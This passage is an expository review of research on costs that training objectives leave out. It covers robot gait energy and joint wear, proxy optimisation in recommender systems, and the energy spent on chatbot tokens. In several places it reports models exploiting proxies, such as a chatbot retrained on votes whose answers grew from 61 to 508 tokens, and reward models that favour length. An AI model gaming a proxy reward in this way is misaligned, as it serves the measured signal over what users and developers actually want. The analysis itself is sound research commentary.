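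If raters like gaits that resemble an animal's, their votes could therefore favour efficient ones, even though they can't see energy use. But Fu and colleagues show only that efficient gaits tend to look natural, and many wasteful ones may look natural too. They note that movements copied from recordings can look realistic without being efficient for the robot. A dog's gait suits its muscles and tendons, but a robot with the same footfalls has different legs and a different distribution of weight. Fu and colleagues' energy measure also leaves out the heat a motor produces when it strains without moving, so a gait that scores well could still overheat a joint.

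In *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) trained one simulated four-legged robot to imitate recordings of a dog and another with a hand-written reward that included a small torque penalty. At 1 metre per second on flat ground, the imitator had a cost of transport of 1.63, compared with 1.08 for the other. Copying a dog's movements didn't guarantee a dog's efficiency. The two rewards differed in several ways, though, so imitation may not account for the whole gap.

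They then added a reward for leg positions that reduce the impact when a foot lands. For each position, they calculated the impulse of the impact with the joints free to give way and with the joints locked. The reward is larger when the impulse with free joints is smaller relative to the impulse with locked joints. A leg that gives way passes less of the shock to the body, so the motors waste less energy.

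Wang and colleagues report that this cut the cost of transport by up to 32%, but in their detailed results by speed and terrain, the reductions range from almost nothing to about 20%. At 1 metre per second on flat ground, the imitator's cost of transport fell from 1.63 to 1.33, which is still higher than the hand-written reward achieved without the addition. They haven't tried the method on a real robot. Still, two of the robots they compared had the same trotting gait, and the one trained with the impact reward used less mechanical power. A rater who recognised both as a good trot would have missed that difference.

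### Wear as a separate cost

Energy, heat and wear can rise and fall separately. Energy adds up over the whole robot, while overheating depends on the hottest motor. A hot motor also recovers after a rest, but a worn gear doesn't. The usual first estimate of wear is Archard's law:

volume worn away = k × load × sliding distance

where k depends on the materials. Doubling the load doubles the wear, whereas doubling the torque quadruples the heat. A motor that holds a crouch can overheat with hardly any sliding at the joint, while a fast, lightly loaded joint can wear down and stay cool.

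The leg of Theo Jansen's *Strandbeest* walking sculptures is a set of linked bars driven by one crank. Jansen chose the bar lengths with an evolutionary search that scored each candidate only on the path of its foot, ignoring joint wear. Wang (2026), in *Durability-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization of the Jansen Linkage*, searched again with wear as a second objective. The new leg had 56% less calculated wear, and its foot moved more smoothly and in a flatter line along the ground, but it lifted its foot 15% less.

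The original search did not score legs on wear, so the amount of wear was a by-product of the other criteria, not a trade-off for a smooth step. The 56% figure was calculated for ideal joints with no play. *Wear-Clearance-Impact Coupling in the Jansen Linkage* (2026) extends the model to joints that loosen as they wear. The looseness leads to impacts inside the joint, which cause more wear.

Few studies have directly measured gear or joint wear in robots that have learned to walk. Müller and colleagues added a reward for softer footsteps to Olaf's training, which reduced the sound level by 13.5 decibels. They expect it to reduce wear too, but they didn't measure wear. The endurance tests on the Go2 and A1 lasted at most a few hours and recorded temperatures, not gear condition.

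*Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (Meijdam, 2013), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, is one of the few studies of actual breakage. It is about LEO, a small two-legged robot that learned to walk by trial and error on its own hardware. LEO's gears failed sooner early in learning, when it was trying random movements, than later, when it was refining its gait. Sudden changes of torque made the gear teeth separate and strike each other again.

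Meijdam estimated that smoother exploration could make the gears last 108 times as long without harming the learning. The worst damage came from the early attempts, so inspecting the finished walk would reveal little about that damage. Modern robots usually make those attempts in simulation, where no gears can break, so any wear comes mainly from their final gait.

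## A recommender that optimises only what it can observe

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show a user. Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, comment or keep watching, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues' *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Users supply the training signal, much as paid raters do for a robot, but they do so by reacting to what is on the screen, without being asked for a verdict. A platform can learn little from their clicks about the posts the system left out, the regret users feel the next day or the electricity the ranking uses.

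### Two attributes measured and two left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a recommender to illustrate a general model of an AI system whose objective leaves out part of what people want. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value of the feed is their sum. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the attributes compete:

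revenue² + quality² + diversity² + well-being² ≤ 100

Because the limit counts the square of each attribute, raising an attribute uses more of the limit the higher it already is. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, and going from 6 to 7 uses 13. The best feed therefore has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20.

Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer trains the system on revenue plus engagement quality. This sum is the proxy, the objective the system optimises. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and quality are each √50, or about 7.07, and the other two attributes are zero. The true total is then about 14.1.

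A feed that shows the newest posts first might start with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. The table shows revenue and quality rising together in such a feed, from invented starting values.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.00 | 17.56 |
| 4.00 | 5.83 | 8.00 | 19.66 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
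| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.00 | 19.48 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the designer gets what they hoped for, because one more point of revenue and quality reduces diversity and well-being by only 0.3 points. Once revenue and quality reach 7, the next point would reduce diversity and well-being by about 7. Between the fifth row and the last, the proxy gains 0.6 and the true total loses 3.4. Anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

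### Why the omitted attributes fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 generalises the last row. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose diversity were still above its minimum at the end. The system could then lower diversity slightly and use the room this frees under the shared limit to raise revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the system had not finished optimising.

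Reaching the minimum isn't always harmful, and Theorem 2 concerns how much harm it can do. Its condition is that, for every level of true value, the set of states that respect the shared limit and are worth at least that much is compact. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually breaking the limit or dropping below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm, meaning that for any level of value, optimisation ends at or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

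That proviso matters a lot, as the philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If the omitted attributes can't fall very far, optimising the proxy may leave people better off. For example, a feed that started with a total of 12 would gain from the process in the table. Nor can the harm in the feed example be unlimited. A negative value uses as much of the limit as a positive one, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

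Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, even though proxies can clearly fail on such scales. The article proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1, optimisation then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

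The feed in the table meets this condition. With no diversity, the highest possible total is 17.32, from 5.77 of each of the other three attributes. The feed started at 17.56, so even a proxy that left out only diversity would eventually do slight harm.

### Which assumptions hold for real hidden costs

The theorems assume that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something the system can use. This is plausible for a feed, where a slot that goes to clickbait can't go to anything else, but less plausible for motor heat. The Go2 robot trained to stay cool still followed its commands nearly as well, so keeping the motors cool used little that the robot needed for walking. When a cost doesn't compete with anything in the objective, training doesn't push it to its worst value, and it can only drift, like the image generator's electricity use.

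The theorems also describe the end of optimisation and don't predict how soon the harm begins. Developers of language models usually penalise movement away from the starting model, and platforms revise their objectives all the time. A company that stopped at the third row of the table would have the best possible feed, but it couldn't tell from the proxy when to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who keeps changing the proxy can avoid the harm. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of the shared limit. In the feed example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current level. Sensitivity starts at 0.25 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer's choice of proxy is right at first. When every attribute reaches 5, all the sensitivities are 0.1. Beyond that point, the designer should switch to diversity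 and well-being. Small steps towards the most sensitive attributes are guaranteed to help, as long as the system doesn't waste any of the limit.

To follow this advice, the designer would have to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth makes this objection and suggests the less demanding rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. But people may not notice that things are getting worse when the cost is hidden.

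Some omitted attributes can fall much further than others. An overheating Go2 shuts itself down, and a feed can't become less diverse than a single topic. The harm from a security hole that exposes millions of customers' records has no comparable limit. Theorem 2 is most relevant to such harms, while the loss from heat or electricity use is usually limited.

### Everything included, but at the wrong weight

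The problem remains even when every attribute is measured. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people do. In some states, no attribute can rise without another falling. If the attributes are bounded, any of these states, including the one people like least, scores highest on some such proxy.

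In the feed example, the worst of these states has 10 points of revenue and none of anything else, for a total of 10. Ordinary weights can produce a state fairly close to it. If the designer includes all four attributes but counts revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others, the system ends with 9.85 of revenue and just under 1 of each of the rest, for a total of 12.8. That is lower than the 14.1 from leaving out diversity and well-being. A smaller error does much less harm, since counting revenue double gives a total of 18.9.

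Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent with accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction. Its objective includes both, but under some weightings its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

Cross and colleagues also examine proxies that developers have tested. Even if the agent's values differ noticeably from people's in only a tiny fraction of possible states, one of those states could be the worst by human standards and the best by the agent's, and a strong optimiser would seek it out. The proof adds a narrow spike to an otherwise accurate value function, a construction they admit is not very natural. They prove that harmful proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

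### Longer sessions with less benefit

So far the designer has measured revenue and quality correctly. But real platforms infer what users want from their behaviour, and people often do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it out of kindness, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

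In their model, the platform wants only to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. Each user has a thoughtful side, which wants a certain number of items, and an impulsive side. After every item there is a probability p that impulse carries the user straight on to the next one. Let N be the average number of items the thoughtful side wants, v the value of each of them, and 1 the value of the time that any item takes. Items beyond the wanted number bring no benefit. On average, then,

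session length = N + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = v × N − session length

The feeds below are invented and use v = 1.5.

| Feed | Items wanted | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More interesting | 13 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more tempting | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

The more interesting feed and the more tempting one both lengthen the average session from 11 items to 14. The platform therefore measures the same improvement, but the more interesting feed makes users better off, while the more tempting one removes three quarters of their benefit.

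With the last feed, a visit leaves users worse off. Those who know their own habits stay away, so the sessions of 19 items never take place. As p rises, engagement grows until p reaches about 0.83, and then these users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who use a platform heavily and then go "cold turkey". Their model shows how such a collapse could happen, but not how common it is.

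Clicks also contain no direct information about items the user never saw. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) discusses recommenders that would choose reports for intelligence analysts. An analyst might gradually receive only reports that support a theory they favour. They would have to notice this bias before they could correct it, which is hard when contrary reports never appear. The analyst's conclusions can also influence which intelligence the agency collects next, so the contrary reports may never be written.

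Besides missing what users never see, engagement is a poor measure of how much they like what they do see. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at a time. Everyone moderately likes the popular items, while a few users love the niche items and the rest slightly dislike them. A click counts the same whether the user is delighted or just content. If niche fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items. A policy that starts with one item of each kind and learns from the user's choices lowers engagement by 0.12% but raises the average benefit to users by 53.4%.

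The size of that gain comes largely from how the model defines a niche item. The fewer fans an item has, the more each fan values it, so their joy averaged over all users is always about 1 point. That is 54% of the roughly 1.86 points per visit that users get from the popular-only feed. Nearly all of the benefit goes to a small minority. The model provides a good reason to occasionally show people something unusual, but real platforms shouldn't expect a 53% gain.

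Showing users only what is good for them can fail too. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. They separate an item's lasting value from its immediate appeal and recommend items according to the value users will get from what they actually choose. Those choices include activities off the platform, so the best recommendation for a student with an exam the next day may be nothing. They estimate both qualities from users' choices and ratings, assuming that people think more about lasting value when they rate an item than when they choose it. The method outperformed its competitors in simulations and on film ratings, though neither was a test on a live platform.

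### Asking users and scoring quality

Platforms already use signals other than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and on published studies, company statements and leaked documents. Much of the evidence therefore comes from companies that have an interest in the results and have released only some of them.

In two of their cases, a cost showed up in engagement only after a delay. Facebook removed some quality scores, including its clickbait penalty, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was growing. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launch,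 which would have been too short to detect either reversal.

Ranking by engagement and quality scores can also be better than no ranking. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Those users also spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Real feeds therefore differ from the pure engagement maximisers in the models above.

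A platform can also ask a sample of users about single items, for example whether a post was worth their time. It then trains a model to predict the answers and uses the predictions to rank posts for everyone. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can help when a platform applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day test, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

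Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more recent survey of this kind. Meta asked users in the middle of their video feed how well a video matched their interests. Its earlier rules for detecting true interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the matches they identified were wrong by the users' own account. The survey corrects mistakes about what people enjoy at the time, but it can't capture regret the next morning or interest in videos the feed never offered.

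Users can also correct a feed themselves, but on most platforms only a few per cent touch any ranking control other than following accounts. Negative feedback is still valuable where it exists. Facebook trained a model on signals such as closing a post to predict what people would dislike, and used it in ranking. "Worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

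Effects on users' lives are much harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual standards, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found that general well-being was no different among users who had gone six months without it. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced negative comparisons with other people by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

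These results count against the idea that an ordinary change in ranking does large, widespread psychological harm within a few months. They are weaker evidence about harm that builds up over years or falls on a small group. A feed full of diet videos may be harmless to most people and bad for someone with an eating disorder, and an average over all users would hide the difference. Publishers also adapt to a new ranking, which changes what everyone sees, including the users in the comparison group. A platform that trains on user responses gets clicks every second, but well-being reacts too weakly and too slowly to serve as a training signal.

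### Electricity that no user sees

Users can't tell from a recommender's output how much computing energy it used, even in hindsight. Two systems can produce the same list of films using very different amounts of electricity. To find out how much energy goes into a typical research paper on recommenders, Vente, Wegmeth and colleagues (2024), in *From Clicks to Carbon*, ran 23 recommendation algorithms on 13 datasets and measured the computers' consumption with a smart power plug.

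An average run of one algorithm on one dataset used 0.51 kWh. From a study of papers at the field's main conference in 2023, they concluded that a typical paper compares 7 algorithms on 3 datasets and tries 16 settings for each:

7 × 3 × 16 × 0.51 kWh ≈ 171 kWh

Researchers also run failed attempts, early versions and tests. Vente and colleagues asked developers of recommender software and other practitioners how much these runs increase energy use, and the median answer was a factor of 40. That gives 6,854 kWh per paper, or 3,297 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent at the world's average emissions from electricity. The factor of 40 is the weakest part of the estimate, because it rests on a few people's judgement and accounts for all but 2.5% of the total. *Green Recommender Systems* (2025), an extended study by Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues, gives a lower figure of 2,909 kg in its abstract.

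The comparison between algorithms doesn't depend on that factor. Deep learning methods used about eight times as much energy per run as older methods but were no more accurate on average. One deep learning method, MacridVAE, used 1.79 kWh per run, while a simple method that looks for users with similar tastes used 0.03 kWh and was nearly as accurate. Vente and colleagues ran each algorithm once with its default settings, so tuning could change the accuracy ranking. Tuning would also multiply the energy use of both methods.

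In the feed model, the system sacrifices omitted attributes because it gains from doing so. Here, using more electricity often did not improve accuracy. A workstation with a powerful graphics card also used ten times as much energy as a laptop for the same experiments, although it finished in a third of the time.

A researcher with one computer can measure this energy use fairly easily. *EMERS* (Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues, 2024) presents free software that reads a smart plug during an experiment and reports the energy used. The reading covers the whole machine, including memory and cooling, which often have no sensors of their own. Totals from two brands of plug on the same experiment differed by less than 0.1%.

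The plug can't separate the experiment from anything else the computer is doing. *Ensembles at Any Cost?* (2026), which used EMERS on combinations of recommenders, recorded 71 watts from its workstation when idle. If a light job raised the draw to 100 watts, the computer would have used 71% of the recorded energy even if it had stayed idle. A researcher can measure the idle draw and subtract it, but this works poorly if other demanding programs are running.

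Many programs and users share a commercial platform's machines, so measuring power at the plug would not show how much electricity one person's feed uses. The experiments also cover training and testing, not years of serving recommendations to the public. *Green Recommender Systems* concludes that nobody can yet accurately estimate the worldwide carbon footprint of recommenders.

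## Chatbot answers and the energy spent writing them

Raters can roughly judge the energy spent on a chatbot's answer from its length, whereas a list of recommended films gives them no such clue. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every extra token takes more energy. However, raters often prefer the longer answer, and many current models also write long stretches of reasoning that raters never see.

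### Tokens written times energy per token

A model first reads the whole prompt, which lets the chip do many calculations in parallel. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) measured both phases on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With efficient serving software, writing one token used 750 to 850 times as much energy as reading one. At that rate, reading a prompt as long as a novel (112,000 tokens) takes about as much energy as writing 150 tokens.

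They ran one request at a time, which exaggerates the gap. A commercial service handles many requests together, so each fetch from memory serves many answers. Reading can use most of the energy when the prompt is very long and the answer very short. In *Towards Green AI*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) gave ten small models thousands of tokens of code and limited each reply to ten tokens. Reading took 65–84% of the energy, compared with at most 23% in their other four set-ups.

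For most answers, then, a simple estimate works well:

energy per answer ≈ tokens written × energy per token

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both factors across a wide range of models. One model, Qwen 3 32B, can answer with or without reasoning first. They tested it on ordinary conversation without reasoning and on graduate-level science questions with reasoning.

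| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 chip | Conversation | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled together | 512 | 128 |
| Tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
| Joules per token | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 |
| Watt-hours per answer | 0.026 | 0.61 |

The energy used to write the conversational answer would power a 10-watt bulb for about 10 seconds, and the energy for the science answer would power it for almost 4 minutes. The science answers had 11 times as many tokens, and each token took twice as much energy. Long answers fill the chip's memory, so it can process fewer requests at once, and the energy for their shared work is divided among fewer of them. Averaged over all the language models tested, the science answers used 25 times as much energy as the conversational ones (4,625 joules against 184) and had about 10 times as many tokens.

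These figures cover only the graphics chips, which account for 50–70% of a data centre's power. They also compare easy questions with hard ones, so they don't show that reasoning would multiply the energy needed to answer any given question by 25.

### Votes for longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded that RLHF relied "to a surprising extent" on making answers longer. More recent evidence shows that longer answers still get more votes, though the size of the effect varies a lot.

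In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same base model into a chatbot. Visitors to a website compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share was 57% when the answers' lengths were within 20% of each other, and 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

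Part of that 72% arises because better models also tend to write longer answers. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of length while controlling for which models were competing and how much formatting they used. When answers from two equally rated models differed in length by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the longer one won an estimated 54% of the votes in the first round, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance, and 60% in the second.

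The effect appears weaker in a much larger collection of votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a website where the French government collects comparisons of chatbots. With similar adjustments, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, or about 52% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer. More bold text had a slightly larger effect, at 11%. Bold text adds only a few tokens, so some of the presentation that wins votes uses hardly any energy.

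Training can amplify even a modest preference. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. In the penalised solution described earlier, with τ = 0.5, the longer answer's share of the output rises from 50% to 69%. If raters choose it 52% of the time, its share rises to 54%. These figures assume that length itself caused the extra votes, which neither study could establish.

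In the second round of *RSI Arena*, AI agents acting as developers used votes to retrain their models. Each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own model and had three more days to improve it. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. If the model's energy use per token stayed the same, a typical answer took about eight times as much energy as before. The model's rating also rose more than any other model's, even after an adjustment for length and formatting.

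Only five of the ten models wrote longer answers after the second round. The median answer from the model trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the model stayed level with the strongest reference model on the adjusted rating. Another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. The questions differed between the two rounds, so small changes in length may mean little, but a change from 61 tokens to 508 is too large for the different questions to explain.

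AI judges can favour length more strongly than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared the two in several languages. When people called a tie and the AI judge chose a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Some judges favoured length slightly less than people did. In medical evaluations, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after accounting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it.

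### Explanation or padding

Raters may be right to prefer longer answers. The DeepSeek-trained model was too terse at first, with a fifth of its first-round answers shorter than 150 characters, so many of its extra tokens were probably useful. The French votes fit the same pattern. Among short answers, those a standard deviation longer had 45% higher odds of winning, but among answers that were already long, the increase was only 6%. One would expect this if people mainly want a complete answer and care much less about length after that.

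Zilinskas and colleagues also found that removing the effect of presentation did not make the ranking of models a better guide to ability. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of benchmark results. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and also adjusting for length and language lowered it to 0.64. The first drop could easily be due to chance, but the results give no reason to treat length as pure bias.

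In other cases the extra length seems to add little. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were longer than the rejected ones but no better on the qualities that matter for safety. A researcher can test whether raters are responding to depth or only to the appearance of depth by comparing answers of equal length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for writing such pairs, in which one answer touches on many aspects of a question to sound comprehensive and the other explains the most relevant aspect properly.

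In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) looked at what the extra tokens contain. They gave 12 language models questions from five datasets, mostly factual, and compared the replies with reference answers. Nearly all the models wrote much more than the reference. Two of the researchers marked up 500 replies by hand and found that only about 42% of the text was the minimal answer. Another 21% was helpful extra information and 11.5% was explanation, while 18% was irrelevant and about 5% was conversational politeness. The rest was mostly repetition.

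They next tried several ways to get shorter replies. The most effective was to add the sentence "Only provide the minimal answer" to the prompt. On average, this made replies about 60% shorter and cut energy use by about 28%, with maximum reductions of 88% and 58%. Energy use probably fell by less than length because the model still had to read the prompt and the energy figure also covered the processor and memory.

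Poddar and colleagues report that quality improved, but they measured it by word overlap with reference answers, not by asking people. Averaged over the ten open models, the share of each reply that matched the reference rose from 14% to 30%, while the share of the reference that appeared in the reply fell from 52% to 43%. They call this drop marginal, but it may mean the short replies left out some of what the reference contained. The reference answers were short, so the measure almost automatically favours brevity.

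One of their questions was how many metres are in 29 centimetres. By default, the model Gemma 2 explained the conversion step by step, but with the added instruction it wrote only "0.29". The short answer is enough for someone filling in a form but doesn't help a child learn to convert units, and an overlap score doesn't take into account which of them is reading.

Solovyeva and Castor found that three of their ten coding models kept writing after finishing the requested function, adding blank space and other text that nobody needed. Stopping them at that point saved 44–89% of the energy without changing the code's accuracy.

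Still, a few needless paragraphs use little energy. At Qwen's conversational rate, 400 extra tokens take about 60 joules. That is roughly 300 words, which take over a minute to read. A laptop drawing 20 watts uses about 1,500 joules in that time. The reader's wasted minute almost certainly matters more than the energy, and raters experience it themselves. If they prefer the longer answer anyway, either they find it useful or they have skimmed it and mistaken length for care. In the second case, they have misjudged the answer in front of them, and learning the energy figure would do little to correct that.

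### Reasoning that nobody reads

Hidden reasoning can use far more energy than visible padding, and it takes up none of the reader's time. Many chatbots write this reasoning before the answer, then show only a summary of it or nothing. Poddar and colleagues found that even on everyday factual questions, reasoning made up 53–74% of the tokens from two DeepSeek reasoning models. These models wrote about 550 to 760 tokens in total, compared with about 160 from Gemma 2.

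Suppose two models give identical answers, one after 500 tokens of reasoning and the other after 5,000. At Qwen's higher rate of 0.312 joules per token, the reasoning takes 156 joules for the first and 1,560 for the second. As with the image generator's short and long runs, raters have no reason to prefer the one that used less energy, and if the longer reasoning visibly improved the answer, they would tend to prefer that one.

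In a comparison of models, *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) reports the energy used to answer a school problem about guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model, solved it with 82 joules, and DeepSeek-R1 8B, a reasoning model, solved it with 2,864. The excerpts printed from their answers go through the same steps in nearly the same words. Some of the 35-fold difference comes from the second model's size, but Llama 3.1 8B, which has about as many parameters and doesn't reason first, used only 638 joules, though it got the answer wrong.

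Raters are probably not the main reason that models reason at such length. Developers train reasoning largely on problems where a program checks the final answer, and a reward for correct answers does not penalize length unless the developer adds a penalty. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes this stage of training for the Olmo 3 models, in which practice attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, generating these attempts used 87% of the energy for all reasoning-specific training. The stage improved scores on complex reasoning by 5 to 6 points and on following instructions by 8 to 13. But as with the walking robot that overheated, the reward left out a drawback of the behavior, and not because a rater had overlooked it.

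Hidden reasoning can still affect what raters see. *RSI Arena* hid the reasoning from voters but limited the total length of each answer. One model, trained by Muse Spark 1.3, had the best score of the ten on a mathematics competition, but it reasoned for so long that it used up the limit in 8.6% of its answers, and the website had to make it write a final answer. Voters ranked it eighth, but they were reacting to answers that the limit had cut short or forced. A higher limit would have removed those bad answers, and with them this sign of the model's long reasoning.

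### Who already pays for the tokens

Unlike most hidden costs, this one falls on someone with a strong reason to reduce it. The provider pays for the electricity and the chips, and both bills grow with the number of tokens. Many data centres also can't get as much power as they want. Chung and colleagues point out that the number of tokens generated per second for each watt is the inverse of the energy per token. An operator who halves the energy per token can therefore serve twice as many users from the same supply. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee gains directly from shorter answers. One that charges by the token has less reason to shorten them, but its customers have a reason to switch to a model that gives shorter answers.

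Users can also notice hidden reasoning through the delay it causes. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning keep the user waiting for 50 seconds. A paid rater who compares two stored answers doesn't experience the wait. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French website, lists slow generation as a possible influence on votes but doesn't measure it. The site shows both answers at the same time, which should make it harder to tell which model was slow.

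Developers can also act on length directly, most simply with a penalty that subtracts a small amount of reward for every token. With a penalty of half a point per 1,000 tokens, 400 tokens of padding increase the total reward only if they raise the raters' score by more than 0.2 points. The same threshold applies to a useful explanation of that length, so the penalty can also discourage useful explanations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions, varying the length of the answers separately from their correctness. An older reward model scored wordy answers higher, but some of the best current ones had overcorrected and scored them lower.

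*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a similar problem from earlier research. Two methods of removing length bias from reward models weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the models worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Developers who want less padding therefore have to identify which tokens are padding, which they can't do just by counting tokens.

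Another approach is to include energy use in the training objective, so that the model learns when using more energy is worthwhile. One possible measure is correct answers per joule, which *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses to compare different limits on reasoning. This measure would have a serious flaw as a training objective, because a model that is right half the time using 10 joules per answer would score five times as high as one that is always right using 100 joules, and few users would want the less accurate model.

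Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this by considering energy only when the answer is correct. They trained a router, a small language model that reads each question and decides which of nine models of different sizes should answer it. They first had all nine models answer every training question, and recorded whether each answer was right and how much energy it used. The router then received a fixed penalty for choosing a model that got the question wrong. It received a reward for choosing one that got it right, and the reward was smaller the higher that model ranked in energy use on the question. On the jelly bean problem, this scheme would favour the 82-joule answer over the 2,864-joule one and penalise the 638-joule one.

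On test questions from seven benchmarks, the models the router chose used an average of 1,692 joules per answer, about 23% less than the 2,192 joules used with UniRoute, an existing router with similar accuracy. These figures leave out the router's own energy use, which is probably small because it writes only its choice. The reward depends on the order of the models and not on the gaps between them, so a step down the ranking lowers the reward by the same amount whether it wastes 5 joules or 2,000. The method also needs questions with checkable answers, which developers lack when they turn to raters.

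### Costs outside the provider's bill

The provider doesn't pay for all the effects that an answer has on other people. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the emissions and water use of commercial chatbots. For OpenAI's models, it used rates of 0.35 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent and about 3.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. Most of that water goes to power generation rather than on-site cooling. Qwen's science answer took 0.61 watt-hours on the chip, or roughly 1 watt-hour with the rest of the data centre included. At the rates used for OpenAI's models, it would cause about a third of a gram of emissions and use 3.4 millilitres of water. A billion such answers would cause about 350 tonnes of emissions and use 3.4 million litres of water.

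The energy per answer is harder to establish for commercial models, because their providers seldom publish it. Jegham and colleagues inferred it from the speed of each service and the likely hardware. They estimated that a short answer from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, uses 0.42 watt-hours, about 16 times the figure for a conversational answer from Qwen. GPT-4o may well be larger, and their estimate covers the whole data centre, but they assumed that the chips handle only 8 requests together. Chung and colleagues found that handling more requests together can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, so this assumption alone could account for much of the difference.

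The effect on neighbours is the least certain part. Averages per kilowatt-hour don't show that a data centre drawing too much power can make the local grid less reliable, or that a litre of water matters more in a dry region.

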